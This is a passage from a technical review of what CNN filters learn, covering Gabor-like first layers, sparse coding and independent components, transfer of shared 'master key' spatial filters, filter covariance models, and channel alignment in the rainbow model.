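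A measure that doesn't depend on the size of the weights gives a more mixed result. Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps*, needed band-pass filters for a theory of max pooling and counted how many first-layer channels qualified. They found 26 of 64 in their version of AlexNet and 22 of 64 in ResNet-34. For each of these they then placed a square window in the plane of spatial frequencies where it captured the most energy:

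| Network | Gabor-like channels | Window's share of the half-plane | Energy inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26 of 64 | 3% | 67% |
| ResNet-34 | 22 of 64 | 12.5% | 76% |

The third column, calculated from the window sizes, shows the score of a filter whose energy is spread evenly. The selected filters are far more concentrated, but a third of the energy in AlexNet's and a quarter in ResNet's still lies outside the window. Leterme and colleagues call these shares quite high. The two shares are not directly comparable because ResNet's window has four times the area. Well under half of the channels are Gabor-like by this count, whereas *GaborNet* describes first layers as mostly Gabor-like.

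### How a trained layer differs from a designed bank

*GaborNet* initializes its filters from a regular grid in which each frequency is the previous one divided by $\sqrt2$, giving wavelengths of 4, 5.7, 8 and 11.3 pixels, and so on. The frequencies in a trained first layer do not follow this regular spacing. Its filters all have the same width in pixels, and an 11-pixel filter cannot contain a full cycle of a 20-pixel wave, so coarser patterns are left to later layers.

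*Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) fits Gabor functions to the early filters of a small network and finds that their orientations are spread quite evenly. However, the analysis includes only the 48 filters that correlate best with their fits, so the result doesn't describe the whole layer. The network also has an extra layer with a single filter before the Gabor-like ones. *LGN-CNN* (2019), which studies the same kind of design, reports that adding this layer changes how elongated the Gabor filters are, so their aspect ratio depends partly on the architecture.

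Designers of wavelet banks usually aim for a tight frame, in which the squared frequency responses of all the filters add up to the same value at every frequency. The outputs then preserve the image's energy, up to a constant factor. *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021) points out that learned first layers may resemble wavelets without forming a tight frame. Classification doesn't require one, and a network can leave out frequencies that don't help distinguish the classes.

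Ordinary training doesn't prevent two filters from becoming near-copies. Some near-copies with reversed signs are useful, because the rectifier sets negative outputs to zero. A network that needs to detect both dark-to-bright and bright-to-dark edges must therefore store the same pattern twice, once with each sign. Among their worst fits, Hadji and Wildes found filters that were flat or had no discernible structure, and concluded that learning had apparently failed there.

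### Sparse coding

In the 1990s, well before AlexNet, Olshausen and Field obtained Gabor-like patterns from photographs without any labels. They set out the method at length in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). It describes a small image patch $I$ as a weighted sum of learned patterns $\phi_i$, using as few of them as possible, and minimises

$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big(I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i).$$

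The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the patch and the weighted sum. All patches share the same patterns $\phi_i$, but each has its own numbers $a_i$. The second term adds a penalty $S$ for every nonzero $a_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error.

If the penalty on a pattern's strength $a$ is $S(a)=|a|$, a code that uses one pattern at strength 1 has a total penalty of 1, while a code that uses two patterns at strength 0.71 each has a total penalty of 1.42. The sum of squares is about 1 for both codes, so if $S$ were the square, the penalty would not favour the sparser one.

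Learning alternates between two steps. The computer first holds the patterns fixed and finds the best $a_i$ for each patch. It then holds the $a_i$ fixed and adjusts each pattern to reduce the remaining error, giving the most weight to the patches that use it. The size of the patterns must be limited, because otherwise the method could reduce the quantity being minimized just by enlarging every $\phi_i$ and shrinking every $a_i$.

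Photographs contain many edges, each confined to a small area. One short oriented pattern in the right place can nearly reproduce an edge, whereas waves that cross the whole patch must be combined in large numbers so that they cancel everywhere else. The sparsity penalty therefore favours local, oriented patterns. "Overcomplete" in the title means that there are more patterns than pixels, so each patch can be described in several ways and the penalty determines which is used. The $\phi_i$ differ from convolutional filters in that they are building blocks for the image, and the best value of each $a_i$ depends on which other patterns are in use.

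### Independent components

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, start from a similar model, $x=As$, in which a patch $x$ is a mixture of hidden causes $s$. They look for filters, the rows of a matrix $W$, whose outputs $u=Wx$ recover those causes. They choose $W$ to make the outputs statistically independent, so that knowing one output gives no information about another.

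Uncorrelated outputs are not enough. With unit variances, zero correlation requires only that

$$W^{T}W=\langle xx^{T}\rangle^{-1},$$

where the right-hand side is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the pixels. If $W$ satisfies this, so does $RW$ for any rotation $R$. One solution, principal component analysis, gives waves that fill the whole patch. Another gives spots one pixel wide with a surround of the opposite sign. Neither has short oriented filters, so the correlations between pixels cannot by themselves explain the stripes in AlexNet.

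To choose among the rotations, Bell and Sejnowski pass each output through the S-shaped function $y=1/(1+e^{-u})$ and maximise the joint entropy of the results. Joint entropy is high when each output spreads over its range and no output predicts another. The weights change in proportion to

$$\big(I+(1-2y)\,u^{T}\big)W,$$

with $I$ now the identity matrix. Learning settles when this is zero on average, which for two different outputs means that $(2y_i-1)\,u_j$ averages to zero. Since $y_i$ is a curved function of $u_i$, this condition involves more than pairwise correlations. The method suits causes that are usually near zero and occasionally large.

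Bell and Sejnowski trained their filters on 17,595 patches of 12×12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. A shorter version of the work, *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, sorts the 144 filters into 106 oriented ones, 37 small checkerboards and one that measures average brightness. The outputs had an excess kurtosis of 10.0, compared with 3.7 for principal components and 4.5 for centre-surround filters. Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian distribution and high for one with a sharp peak and long tails. The filters covered only a narrow range of spatial frequencies. When Bell and Sejnowski used images that Olshausen had already filtered, however, the patterns came out as Gabor patches at several scales, so the preparation of the images accounts for part of the result.

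Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, looked for the same process in convolutional networks. They tracked the excess kurtosis of first-layer outputs in three networks during training on ImageNet. It stayed near zero at first, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps and then levelled off. In AlexNet, Gabor filters formed during the rise. This fits the idea that training moves the filters toward non-Gaussian directions, but the timing alone does not prove it, because Gabor filters produce strongly non-Gaussian outputs on photographs however they form.

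Ricci and colleagues also proved that FastICA, the most popular algorithm for finding independent components, needs on the order of $d^4$ samples to find one hidden direction among $d$ dimensions in a simple artificial data set. A 12×12 patch has 144 dimensions, so $d^4$ is about 430 million. On ImageNet patches, FastICA succeeded with on the order of $d^2$ samples, or about 21,000 for the same patch size. Ricci and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly non-Gaussian real images are.

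### Visual cortex and a rival explanation

Olshausen and Field, like Bell and Sejnowski, took the resemblance between their patterns and the receptive fields of simple cells as evidence that the visual cortex encodes images efficiently. A convolutional network trained on labels gives weaker support to that idea, because it wasn't trained to encode images efficiently. Similar responses also don't require similar filters. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* compared networks with human brain scans by measuring whether the same pairs of images produced similar responses in both. For the primary visual cortex, the untrained network scored 0.034 higher than the trained one.

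Hadji and Wildes offer an explanation that doesn't depend on images. If the input to a convolution is a pure wave, the output is the same wave multiplied by a constant, whatever the filter. This makes waves the natural building blocks of convolution, and a wave restricted to a small window is a Gabor filter. They infer that any method that tries to represent its whole input with local filters will end up with Gabor filters, and cite a 1986 study by Linsker in which oriented filters emerged from random noise.

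The mathematics is correct, but it does not single out Gabor filters, because single-pixel filters can also represent every possible input. The CIFAR-10 result is a counterexample to the claim that convolution itself determines what a network learns. Linsker's result shows that oriented filters can arise without natural images. But even when the input is noise, a layered network can create structure, because units with overlapping inputs have correlated outputs and the later layers therefore no longer receive pure noise.

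### What the filters reveal about the task

Sparse coding, independent component analysis and supervised classification all produce oriented filters from photographs, even though their objectives differ and only classification uses labels. Finding such filters in a network is therefore weak evidence about its task. A classifier that relies on an animal's shape and one that relies on a watermark in the corner could both have the same edge detectors in their first layer.

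The details of the filters depend on the training. *The Shape of Events* (2026) compares ResNet-34 models trained with different signals. A model trained only on the outputs of a teacher network for event data had smoother first-layer filters, with a channel correlation of 0.747. Adding the usual classification loss lowered the correlation to 0.544, close to the baseline model's value.

In *Parametric Scattering Networks*, the filters start as a tight frame of Morlet wavelets, and training adjusts only their width, orientation, frequency and aspect ratio. Training made the filters more selective for orientation on CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, and less selective on a collection of textures. The paper suggests that recognising objects relies more on edges than recognising textures does. The final filters could perhaps show whether a network was trained to classify textures or objects, but not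 which ones.

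## Do the deeper layers use the same few spatial filters?

In depthwise-separable networks, layers at every depth largely use the same handful of filter shapes. The most common shape has almost no pattern, just one strong weight in the centre with a little blur around it. In networks with standard convolutions, the filters vary more gradually, and the last layers differ most from the rest.

### The older view

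For years the usual view was that early filters are general and deep ones are specialised. This view goes back to *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), in which Yosinski and colleagues tested whether filters learned for one task help with another. They split ImageNet into man-made and natural things and trained a network on the man-made half. They copied its first $n$ layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the natural half. Copying more than about three layers made the new network clearly worse, so they concluded that the deeper layers had specialised in man-made things.

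In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt Tiny but copied only the spatial filters. When they copied the filters of all 18 layers from a network trained on the man-made half, accuracy on the natural half was 86.9%, the same as for a network that had learned its own filters. Shuffling the copied filters randomly across layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2%. Repeating the filters of the first three layers through the rest of the network again gave 86.9%.

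The two experiments differ in which weights they froze, as well as in architecture. Yosinski and colleagues froze whole layers, including the weights that combine channels, while the ConvNeXt experiment let those weights adapt. ConvNeXt Tiny has 6,624 spatial filters of 49 weights each, a little over 1% of the weights in its blocks. The ConvNeXt result shows that spatial filters learned for one task work well for another, but it provides little evidence about whether the units built from those filters do too.

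Freezing the channel weights instead gave very different results. On a collection of food photographs, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 63.6%. The frozen weights came from a network trained on the same photographs, so specialisation cannot explain the loss. Babaiee and colleagues suspect a difficulty in training. Layers trained together depend on each other, so training new layers around frozen ones may not find weights that fit. The same difficulty could explain part of the loss in 2014.

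They also copied whole layers between ResNets, which use standard convolutions. ResNet-50 kept 92.5% of its accuracy on the natural half with all 49 convolutional layers copied and frozen. The smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less, close to what the 2014 network kept. If depth itself caused specialisation, the deeper networks should have lost more. ResNet-50 still lost 7.5% of its accuracy, so its layers are not completely general.

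### Filters from other images and other networks

In a harder test, Babaiee and colleagues copied filters between networks trained on unrelated images. They trained ConvNeXt Femto, a small version of ConvNeXt, on six image collections and swapped the spatial filters of all layers between the resulting networks. A network with copied filters benefits from two rounds of training, so for a fair baseline they also copied each network's filters into a new network trained on the same collection. On about 3,700 photographs of cats and dogs, this baseline reached 52.4% accuracy. Filters from food photographs raised accuracy by 9.5 points, and filters from hand-drawn sketches raised it by 11.5. When the researchers copied the food filters one layer at a time, accuracy on the pets rose over the first eight layers and then stayed level through the deepest ones.

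In the other direction, filters learned from the pets lowered accuracy on food by 9.1 points. Babaiee and colleagues conclude that larger collections produce more general filters. Most of the pairs fit that conclusion, but 50,000 sketches produced better filters for the pets than 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, which raised accuracy by only 3.6 points. They hypothesize that spatial filters tend towards the same general sets "regardless of the specific dataset, task, or architecture". These results suggest that a network needs enough varied images before its filters reach those sets.

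The filters also transfer between architectures. HorNet is a family of depthwise-separable networks whose blocks differ considerably from ConvNeXt's. When spatial filters from a HorNet trained on food were placed in ConvNeXt Femto and frozen, the network reached 55.5% on the pets, 3.1 points above the baseline.

### How the weights vary together

Filters can be general without being few in number. One way to describe all the filters in a layer together is by their covariance matrix. For 7×7 filters, this is a 49×49 matrix with one entry for each pair of positions. An entry is positive if the weights at those two positions tend to be high or low together across the layer's filters. Guth and Ménard (2024) compare networks by the leading eigenvectors of these matrices.

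Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, computed the filters' covariance matrices for ConvNeXt and for ConvMixer, a simpler depthwise-separable network. Neighbouring weights tend to vary together, and the weights near the centre vary most. In early layers nearly all the variation is at the centre, and it spreads outward with depth. The filters of the first and last layers therefore come from different distributions, even if shuffling them lowers accuracy only slightly.

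Trockman and colleagues then wrote down a formula for the matrix that requires no trained network. If $p$ and $q$ are two positions measured from the centre and $z(p)=e^{-|p|^2/2s}$, it simplifies to

$$\Sigma(p,q)=\tfrac12\big[z(p-q)\,(z(p)+z(q))-z(p)\,z(q)\big],$$

where differences wrap around at the border of the filter and $s$ grows with depth. The first term makes neighbours alike. The second pushes apart weights on opposite sides of the centre. At $s=0.5$, the pixels directly left and right of the centre have a correlation of about −0.2, before a correction that turns the matrix into a valid covariance. Filters drawn from this distribution thus have some tendency to be bright on one side and dark on the other, like a rough first derivative.

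To test the formula, they drew the filters of ConvNeXt Tiny at random from it, froze them and trained only the other weights for 50 passes through ImageNet. The network reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 76.0% when the filters were learned as usual and 64.2% when the frozen filters had independent random weights. In ConvNeXt Atto, a much smaller network, the drawn filters trailed the learned ones by more than five points. The drawn filters all differ from one another, and none has to look like a clean derivative or blur. Most of the advantage of learned filters over independent random ones in ConvNeXt Tiny therefore comes from rough statistics of the weights, which don't require a fixed set of shapes.

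The statistics also carry over between networks. Trockman and colleagues measured the covariance in a ConvMixer with 32 channels per layer and used it to draw starting filters for a 256-channel ConvMixer. For filters larger than 3×3, this worked better than using the covariance measured in a 256-channel network. Their formula worked poorly for 3×3 filters, which they believe have a different structure.

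### From thousands of filters to eight

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* that most spatial filters in these networks are scaled copies of just eight patterns, with a constant added. This claim is much stronger than that of the group's earlier clustering study, which sorted more than 90% of ConvNeXt's filters, and more than 95% of ConvNeXt V2's, into clusters related to Gaussians and their derivatives. Filters in those clusters can have any width and any amount of noise, whereas the eight patterns are specific grids of numbers.

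The search starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The researchers collected the 7×7 filters from every layer of a range of trained networks, shifted each filter to zero mean and scaled it to unit length. They trained the autoencoder to compress each filter into a code, a single number between 0 and 1, and to rebuild all 49 weights from it. One number cannot hold much detail, so similar filters must have similar codes. Decoding 50 evenly spaced codes gives 50 candidate patterns, which the rest of the search uses.

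Next comes a fit. For each trained filter $f$ and each candidate $x$, with $x$ at zero mean and unit length, the best approximation $ax+b$ has

$$a=\sum_i x_i f_i,\qquad b=\bar f,$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean of the filter's weights. The remaining squared error is $\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2-a^2$, so the winning candidate is the one with the strongest correlation, positive or negative. A filter with a dark centre can use a candidate with a bright one. Each trained filter gives way to its best approximation, and the researchers measure the network's accuracy without any retraining.

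To shorten the list, they removed candidates from ConvNeXt V2 Tiny one at a time, each time dropping the one whose removal hurt accuracy least. Accuracy hardly changed until about ten were left. They kept the ten best, decoded four more candidates close to each, and repeated the removal, which left eight filters. The same search on the smaller Pico model produced eight similar filters.

| Network | Spatial filters | Original accuracy | 50 candidates | 10 evenly spaced | 8 selected |
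|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3% | 75.0% | 23.4% | 73.1% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 75.4% | 1.0% | 76.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 18,048 | 84.9% | 80.5% | 1.4% | 79.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 27,072 | 85.8% | 83.2% | 3.0% | 81.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 82.8% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 76.0% |
| HorNet Small | 17,232 | 83.5% | 81.3% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

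These numbers are striking because the networks had no chance to adapt. The HorNet results are the most convincing, because the greedy search never used a HorNet. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny does better with the eight selected filters than with all 50 candidates, but the search chose those eight by their effect on that same network.

As a control, Babaiee and colleagues replaced the trained filters with scaled copies of eight random patterns. Accuracy in ConvNeXt V2 fell to about 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among a thousand classes. This control is weak, because a random pattern of 49 numbers hardly correlates with any trained filter, so the replacement comes close to deleting the filters. The ten evenly spaced candidates are a better test because they come from the same decoder as the successful fifty. Accuracy still collapses with them in most of the ConvNeXt networks, so it depends heavily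 on which shapes are on the list.

Larger networks lose less accuracy, with a drop of 7.2 points in Pico and 3.5 in Huge. Either their filters lie closer to the eight patterns, or the networks tolerate bigger errors in their filters. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which, and it would be more informative to measure directly how much of each filter the fit leaves unexplained.

### What the eight filters do

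Filter 8, which Babaiee and colleagues describe as a narrow Gaussian, has a weight of 0.92 in the centre, about 0.15 on the four adjacent pixels and roughly −0.04 nearly everywhere else. Filter 7, which they compare to a difference of Gaussians, has 0.98 in the centre and small negative weights around it. The central pixel accounts for about 85% of the sum of squared weights in Filter 8 and 96% in Filter 7.

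These two are also the most common. Lindeberg and colleagues sorted all 6,624 filters of a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny by which of eight idealised versions fitted best:

| Filter type | Number of filters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow blur (Filter 8) | 4,176 | 63% |
| Sharpening (Filter 7) | 915 | 14% |
| Vertical derivative (Filter 6) | 705 | 11% |
| Horizontal derivative (Filter 5) | 154 | 2% |
| Four small off-centre differences (Filters 1–4) | 674 | 10% |

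About three quarters of the filters belong to types that mostly pass on the value at each position, with slight blurring or sharpening. Fewer than a quarter resemble derivatives. These shares are approximate because every filter was assigned to a type, however badly it fit. Vertical derivatives outnumber horizontal ones of the same kind by more than four to one, whereas a wavelet bank would cover all directions evenly.

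A unit with a simple spatial filter can still respond to something complicated, because the channel it filters may already do so. For example, a channel that responds to dogs' heads will still respond to them after a narrow blur. *Depthwise Convolution is All You Need for Learning Multiple Visual Domains* (2019) compared units in the deep layers of a depthwise-separable ResNet with labelled visual concepts. Some units just after the spatial step matched objects or parts of objects.

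Whether Filter 8 is a blur depends on the constant added to its weights. The extraction set the sum of the weights to zero, which produces the −0.04 background. In this form the filter subtracts a broad local average and gives no response to flat patches, as a wavelet would. Lindeberg and colleagues add about 0.039 to every weight to remove the background, which gives an ordinary Gaussian-like blur that passes flat patches on. In the replacement experiment each filter keeps its own constant $b$, so either version fits a trained filter equally well. One would have to check the means of the trained filters to tell whether nearly two thirds of the network's filters are low-pass or band-pass.

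Lindeberg and colleagues model the off-centre filters, Filters 1–4, as the difference between two adjacent pixels after a slight blur. This gives a positive and a negative lobe of equal strength, but the extracted filters are lopsided. Filter 1 has a weight of 0.94 on one pixel and only −0.23 on its neighbour, so it comes closer to shifting the channel by one pixel than to taking a derivative. Filter 2, with weights of 0.85 and −0.46, is the most balanced of the four. But it reacts noticeably to brightness changes at right angles to its direction, which a clean derivative would not do.

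In the remaining models, Filters 5 and 6 are derivatives at a somewhat coarser scale, Filter 8 is a Gaussian, and Filter 7 is a sharpening filter,

$$1-\gamma\,\nabla^2 g,$$

where 1 stands for the unchanged input and $\gamma$ comes out at about 0.52. Subtracting the Laplacian exaggerates the difference between a pixel and its surroundings. Lindeberg and colleagues tried six ways of choosing the widths and kept the one with the highest accuracy after replacement. The six ranged from 61.0% to 65.7%.

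Replacing ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's 6,624 filters with the eight extracted ones lowered its accuracy by about six points, and replacing those eight with textbook formulas lowered it by another eleven. The trained network evidently depends on the irregularities that the formulas remove.

### Training with the eight filters frozen

A network should do better if its other weights can adjust to the eight filters from the start. Babaiee and colleagues put the filters into ConvNeXt V2, froze them and trained the rest of the network, along with a constant for each filter. The factor $a$ needs no separate training, because the next layer's channel weights can absorb it. The eight-filter networks scored slightly higher than ConvNeXt V2 models without pretraining. The published models are also pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, and the eight-filter networks scored 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 points lower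 than these for Pico, Tiny, Base and Large, a small gap that widens with model size. HorNet Tiny scored half a point lower with the eight filters.

Lindeberg and colleagues found that frozen idealised filters scored nearly as well as ordinary training (82.55% against 82.79%, averaged over three runs). The eight extracted filters scored 82.70% in the same test, so retraining reduced the gap between extracted and idealised filters from eleven points to 0.15.

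Although the frozen filters were idealised, both their arrangement and the starting values of the other weights came from pretrained networks that had learned their own filters. Lindeberg and colleagues gave each channel whichever of the eight types best matched its filter in a fully trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. The shuffling experiment in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* suggests that the arrangement is not crucial, but it used learned filters. Assigning the eight types at random, in the same proportions, would test whether this also holds for idealised filters.

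The experiment also lacks a control that freezes a different set of filters and uses the same training recipe. Trockman and colleagues came within a point of the accuracy of ordinary training with filters drawn from a formula, which suggests that the remaining weights can adapt to many reasonable sets. High accuracy after training is therefore weak evidence that learned filters converge to these particular eight.

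The eight filters beat learned ones on the small collection of pet photographs, where ConvNeXt Femto scored 36.3% with ordinary training, 56.0% with frozen filters from ImageNet and 66.4% with the frozen eight. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the eight filters came last of the three, though only by 0.8 points. A network trained on few images presumably learns noisy spatial filters, and using clean fixed ones avoids this. The pet result fits poorly with the claim that learned filters are close to the eight, since filters from ImageNet should then have done about as well. Babaiee and colleagues report no error bars, so the exact size of these gaps is uncertain.

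### Where the different scales come from

A 7×7 grid has little room for the range of sizes in a wavelet bank. In the idealised models, the blur has a standard deviation of about 0.6 grid steps for Filter 8 and most of the small differences, and about 1 for the larger derivatives. These widths differ by a factor of roughly 1.6, which is less than one doubling.

Most of the range of scales in ConvNeXt comes from downsampling, which its designers fixed before training. The learned filters add only a small variation within each stage. After its initial 4×4 patches, the network halves the resolution three times, so one grid step covers 4, 8, 16 and then 32 pixels of the image. The same narrow blur therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.4 pixels in the first stage and 19 in the last.

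When Lindeberg and colleagues froze the shapes but let training adjust the widths, the two groups' widths moved closer together. The larger derivatives ended at about 0.65 grid steps on average and the small differences at about 0.53. This version used a slightly different discrete Gaussian, so these widths are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The blurs were wider on average, at about 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so some channels were smoothed much more than others. Accuracy rose by only 0.06 points, about as much as it varies from run to run.

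### Standard convolutions

Most of this evidence comes from a few related architectures with large filters. In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) instead studied standard convolutions, collecting over 1.4 billion 3×3 filters from 647 trained networks. The networks cover 11 tasks, from classification to image generation, but more than half are ImageNet classifiers.

They scaled each filter by its largest weight and described it by its coefficients on nine principal components. Since any nine independent patterns would do for that, what matters in the comparison is how often each coefficient value occurs. For two groups of filters $P$ and $Q$, they define the shift as

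$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i \hat a_i\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{sym}}(P_i\,\|\,Q_i),$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the distributions of the $i$-th coefficient, $\hat a_i$ is that component's share of the variance, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{sym}}$ is a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions.

The filters shifted little between most tasks and kinds of image, which agrees with the transfer results for depthwise-separable networks. They differed more between layers that were further apart, and those in the last tenth of the layers differed most from the rest. Among classifiers, the first and last layers also varied most from one network to another. This is partly consistent with the older view that the last layers specialise, but it contradicts the idea that the first layers are the same in every network.

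The variety of filters also declines with depth. Gavrikov and Keuper measure it by the entropy of the variance shares, $-\sum_i\hat a_i\log_{10}\hat a_i$, which falls from an average of 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones, equivalent to a drop from about 5.6 equally strong patterns to about 3.2. Much of this decline is a sign that the networks had more filters than they needed. Networks that were too large for CIFAR-10 had late layers full of near-zero filters and scaled copies of a single pattern, while networks trained to resist deliberate tampering with their input kept more variety.

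In layers that had not degenerated in this way, the coefficients formed smooth, roughly Gaussian clouds. Tight clumps appeared mainly in the degenerated layers. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore found similar distributions across networks, but nothing like eight standard shapes. Each unit in a standard layer also sums the outputs of many filters, so two units whose filters come from the same distribution can respond to entirely different things.

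## What do networks learn in the way they combine channels?

Two small networks can have the same spatial filters but detect different features, so comparing the filters alone would not distinguish them. Suppose each network has one filter for horizontal edges and one for vertical edges, and computes a weighted sum of the two outputs, using its own channel weights. The first network uses the weights (1, 0) and the second uses (0, 1). If the filters output 3 and 0 on a horizontal edge, the first network outputs 3 and the second outputs 0. On a vertical edge, only the second network responds.

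Comparing the channel weights directly can also mislead. If the second network stores its vertical filter first, its weights (0, 1) pick out horizontal edges, and both networks compute the same thing. The order of the channels depends on the random initial weights. Beyond the first layer, whose inputs are the colours of the image, a channel weight can be interpreted only if we know what its channel responds to.

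### Aligning the channels

Reordering the channels is sometimes not enough to make two networks match. One network might detect horizontal and vertical edges where another detects the two diagonals. Before the rectifier, a 45° rotation of the two channel values turns one pair into the other, but no reordering does. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2024), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, therefore allow any rotation or reflection of the channels. If $\phi(x)$ and $\phi'(x)$ are the channel values that the two networks compute for an image $x$, the alignment is the matrix $R$ that solves

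$$\min_{R^{T}R=I}\; E\,\big\|R\,\phi(x)-\phi'(x)\big\|^2 .$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. One averages $\phi'(x)\,\phi(x)^T$ over many images, takes the singular value decomposition $USV^T$ of the result, and sets $R=UV^T$.

The alignment also lets us compare the weights of the next layer. If $\phi'(x)\approx R\,\phi(x)$, a unit with weights $w'$ in the second network responds in nearly the same way as a unit with weights $w$ in the first when $w'\approx Rw$. In the example with the swapped filters, $R$ exchanges the two channels and turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the two units match. We calculate $R$ using only the values that enter a layer, so the fitting does not force the layer's own weights to agree after alignment.

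A best-fitting rotation exists between any two networks, even ones that have nothing in common, so their similarity has to be judged by the error that remains after rotation. Guth and colleagues fitted the rotations on training images and measured this error on test images. As the networks became wider, the error fell in every layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and in most layers of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. In the last few layers of the ResNet, the error was still about as large as the signal at the greatest width they tried.

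### Networks drawn at random

The same paper proposes the rainbow model, in which the units of a layer are independent random draws from one distribution. In this model, the distribution is the same from one training run to the next, up to a rotation, but individual units need not match.

In the simplest version the distribution is Gaussian with zero mean, so the weight covariance $C_j$ of layer $j$ determines it completely. This is the average of $ww^T$ over the layer's units. To build a new layer, one computes

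$$W_j = G_j\,\big(R_{j-1}^{T}\,C_j\,R_{j-1}\big)^{1/2},$$

where $G_j$ contains independent random numbers with variance 1, and $R_{j-1}$ aligns the new network's channels with those of the trained network. The layers have to come one at a time. After drawing the first layer, the computer runs images through it, finds the rotation, rotates the covariance of the second layer and draws that layer, and so on.

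Guth and colleagues prove that all networks drawn this way compute the same function once they are wide enough. The inner product between the channel values of two images is an average over units, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value. Two sets of vectors with the same inner products can differ only by a rotation, and the rotated weights of the next layer cancel it.

Learned scattering networks use fixed wavelets as spatial filters and learn only the weights that combine channels. With seven hidden layers, such a network reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the plain scattering transform and most other methods without learned features stay below 83%. Both kinds of scattering network use wavelets, so much of the gap between them must come from the learned channel weights, although they also differ in depth.

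The learned covariances were approximately low-rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of the variance. In a smaller network with three hidden layers, Guth and colleagues reduced the weights of a 128-channel layer to about 30 directions without losing accuracy. In two networks trained on ImageNet, the typical number of directions grew with depth from about 10 to about 60. Some of these directions can be found without using labels directly. In the early layers of the seven-layer network, the principal components of a layer's inputs gave nearly as good a set of directions as the covariance itself, though they did less well in deeper layers. The test still depended on labels indirectly, because the layers that produced those inputs had been trained with them.

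The strongest test is to replace the trained weights with new ones drawn using only their covariances. At the largest width, the resulting networks reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 89% when Guth and colleagues retrained the final classifier, compared with 92% for the original network. The covariances therefore preserve most of what the network learned. But Guth and colleagues cite a method with no learned features that reaches 90%, so these accuracies do not prove that CIFAR-10 requires learned covariances.

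The Gaussian version fails in narrow networks, and on ImageNet it fails even at the widths people use in practice. It also depends on the fixed wavelets. A Gaussian draw blends many patterns in random proportions, whereas many learned spatial filters each respond to one orientation and one range of frequencies. Trockman and colleagues came close to normal accuracy with Gaussian spatial filters, but they trained all the other weights.

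Where the Gaussian version holds, no single unit has a special role, because any other draw from the same distribution would work as well. Guth and colleagues also found that training the seven-layer network mostly stretched its starting weights along the leading eigenvectors of the final covariance, and left the units' positions relative to one another almost unchanged. Two training runs can therefore end with different units but the same covariance. On ImageNet, where the Gaussian version fails, other researchers have found some units that respond to recognisable things.

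### The same architecture on different images

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, began with ordinary learned filters rather than the fixed wavelets of the rainbow experiments. They trained VGG-11, which has eight convolutional layers, on ImageNet with its filters enlarged to 7×7 to make them easier to see. For each layer, they averaged the covariance of the spatial filters over all pairs of input and output channels, then computed the eigenvectors of the average.

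From the second layer on, the leading eigenvectors were the same patterns in every layer, though a little wider in the deeper ones and sometimes in a different order. These layers differed mainly in how strongly they used each pattern. The first layer had a different set. Networks with 3×3 and 5×5 filters produced recognisably the same patterns, as did networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32×32 pixels. Guth and Ménard judge this agreement by eye. The finding is a weaker claim than the one about eight universal filters because it concerns directions of variation, not the shapes of individual filters. Inspecting the filters one by one had not revealed the common set.

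Guth and Ménard then froze the spatial filters to study the channel weights separately. Each input channel passes through ten fixed filters, the five leading eigenvectors and their negatives. After the rectifier, a learned 1×1 step combines the channels. For a filter output $a$, the rectified values of $a$ and $-a$ add up to $|a|$, and their difference is $a$. The design therefore resembles a scattering network that keeps each filter output alongside its absolute value.

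This network recovered most of the original accuracy, but it learns ten weights for each pair of input and output channels, compared with nine in a standard 3×3 layer. As in the earlier experiments with frozen filters, the channel weights could still adapt considerably.

Comparing channel covariances takes some care, because a layer has about as many weights per unit as it has units. With equal numbers, purely random weights of variance 1 produce eigenvalues of up to 4 where the true value is 1. Guth and Ménard therefore set every eigenvalue below this kind of threshold to zero and shrink the rest. After alignment, they measure the similarity of two covariances by

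$$\cos\theta(C_1,C_2)=\frac{\big\|C_1^{1/2}C_2^{1/2}\big\|_1}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}C_1\,\operatorname{tr}C_2}},$$

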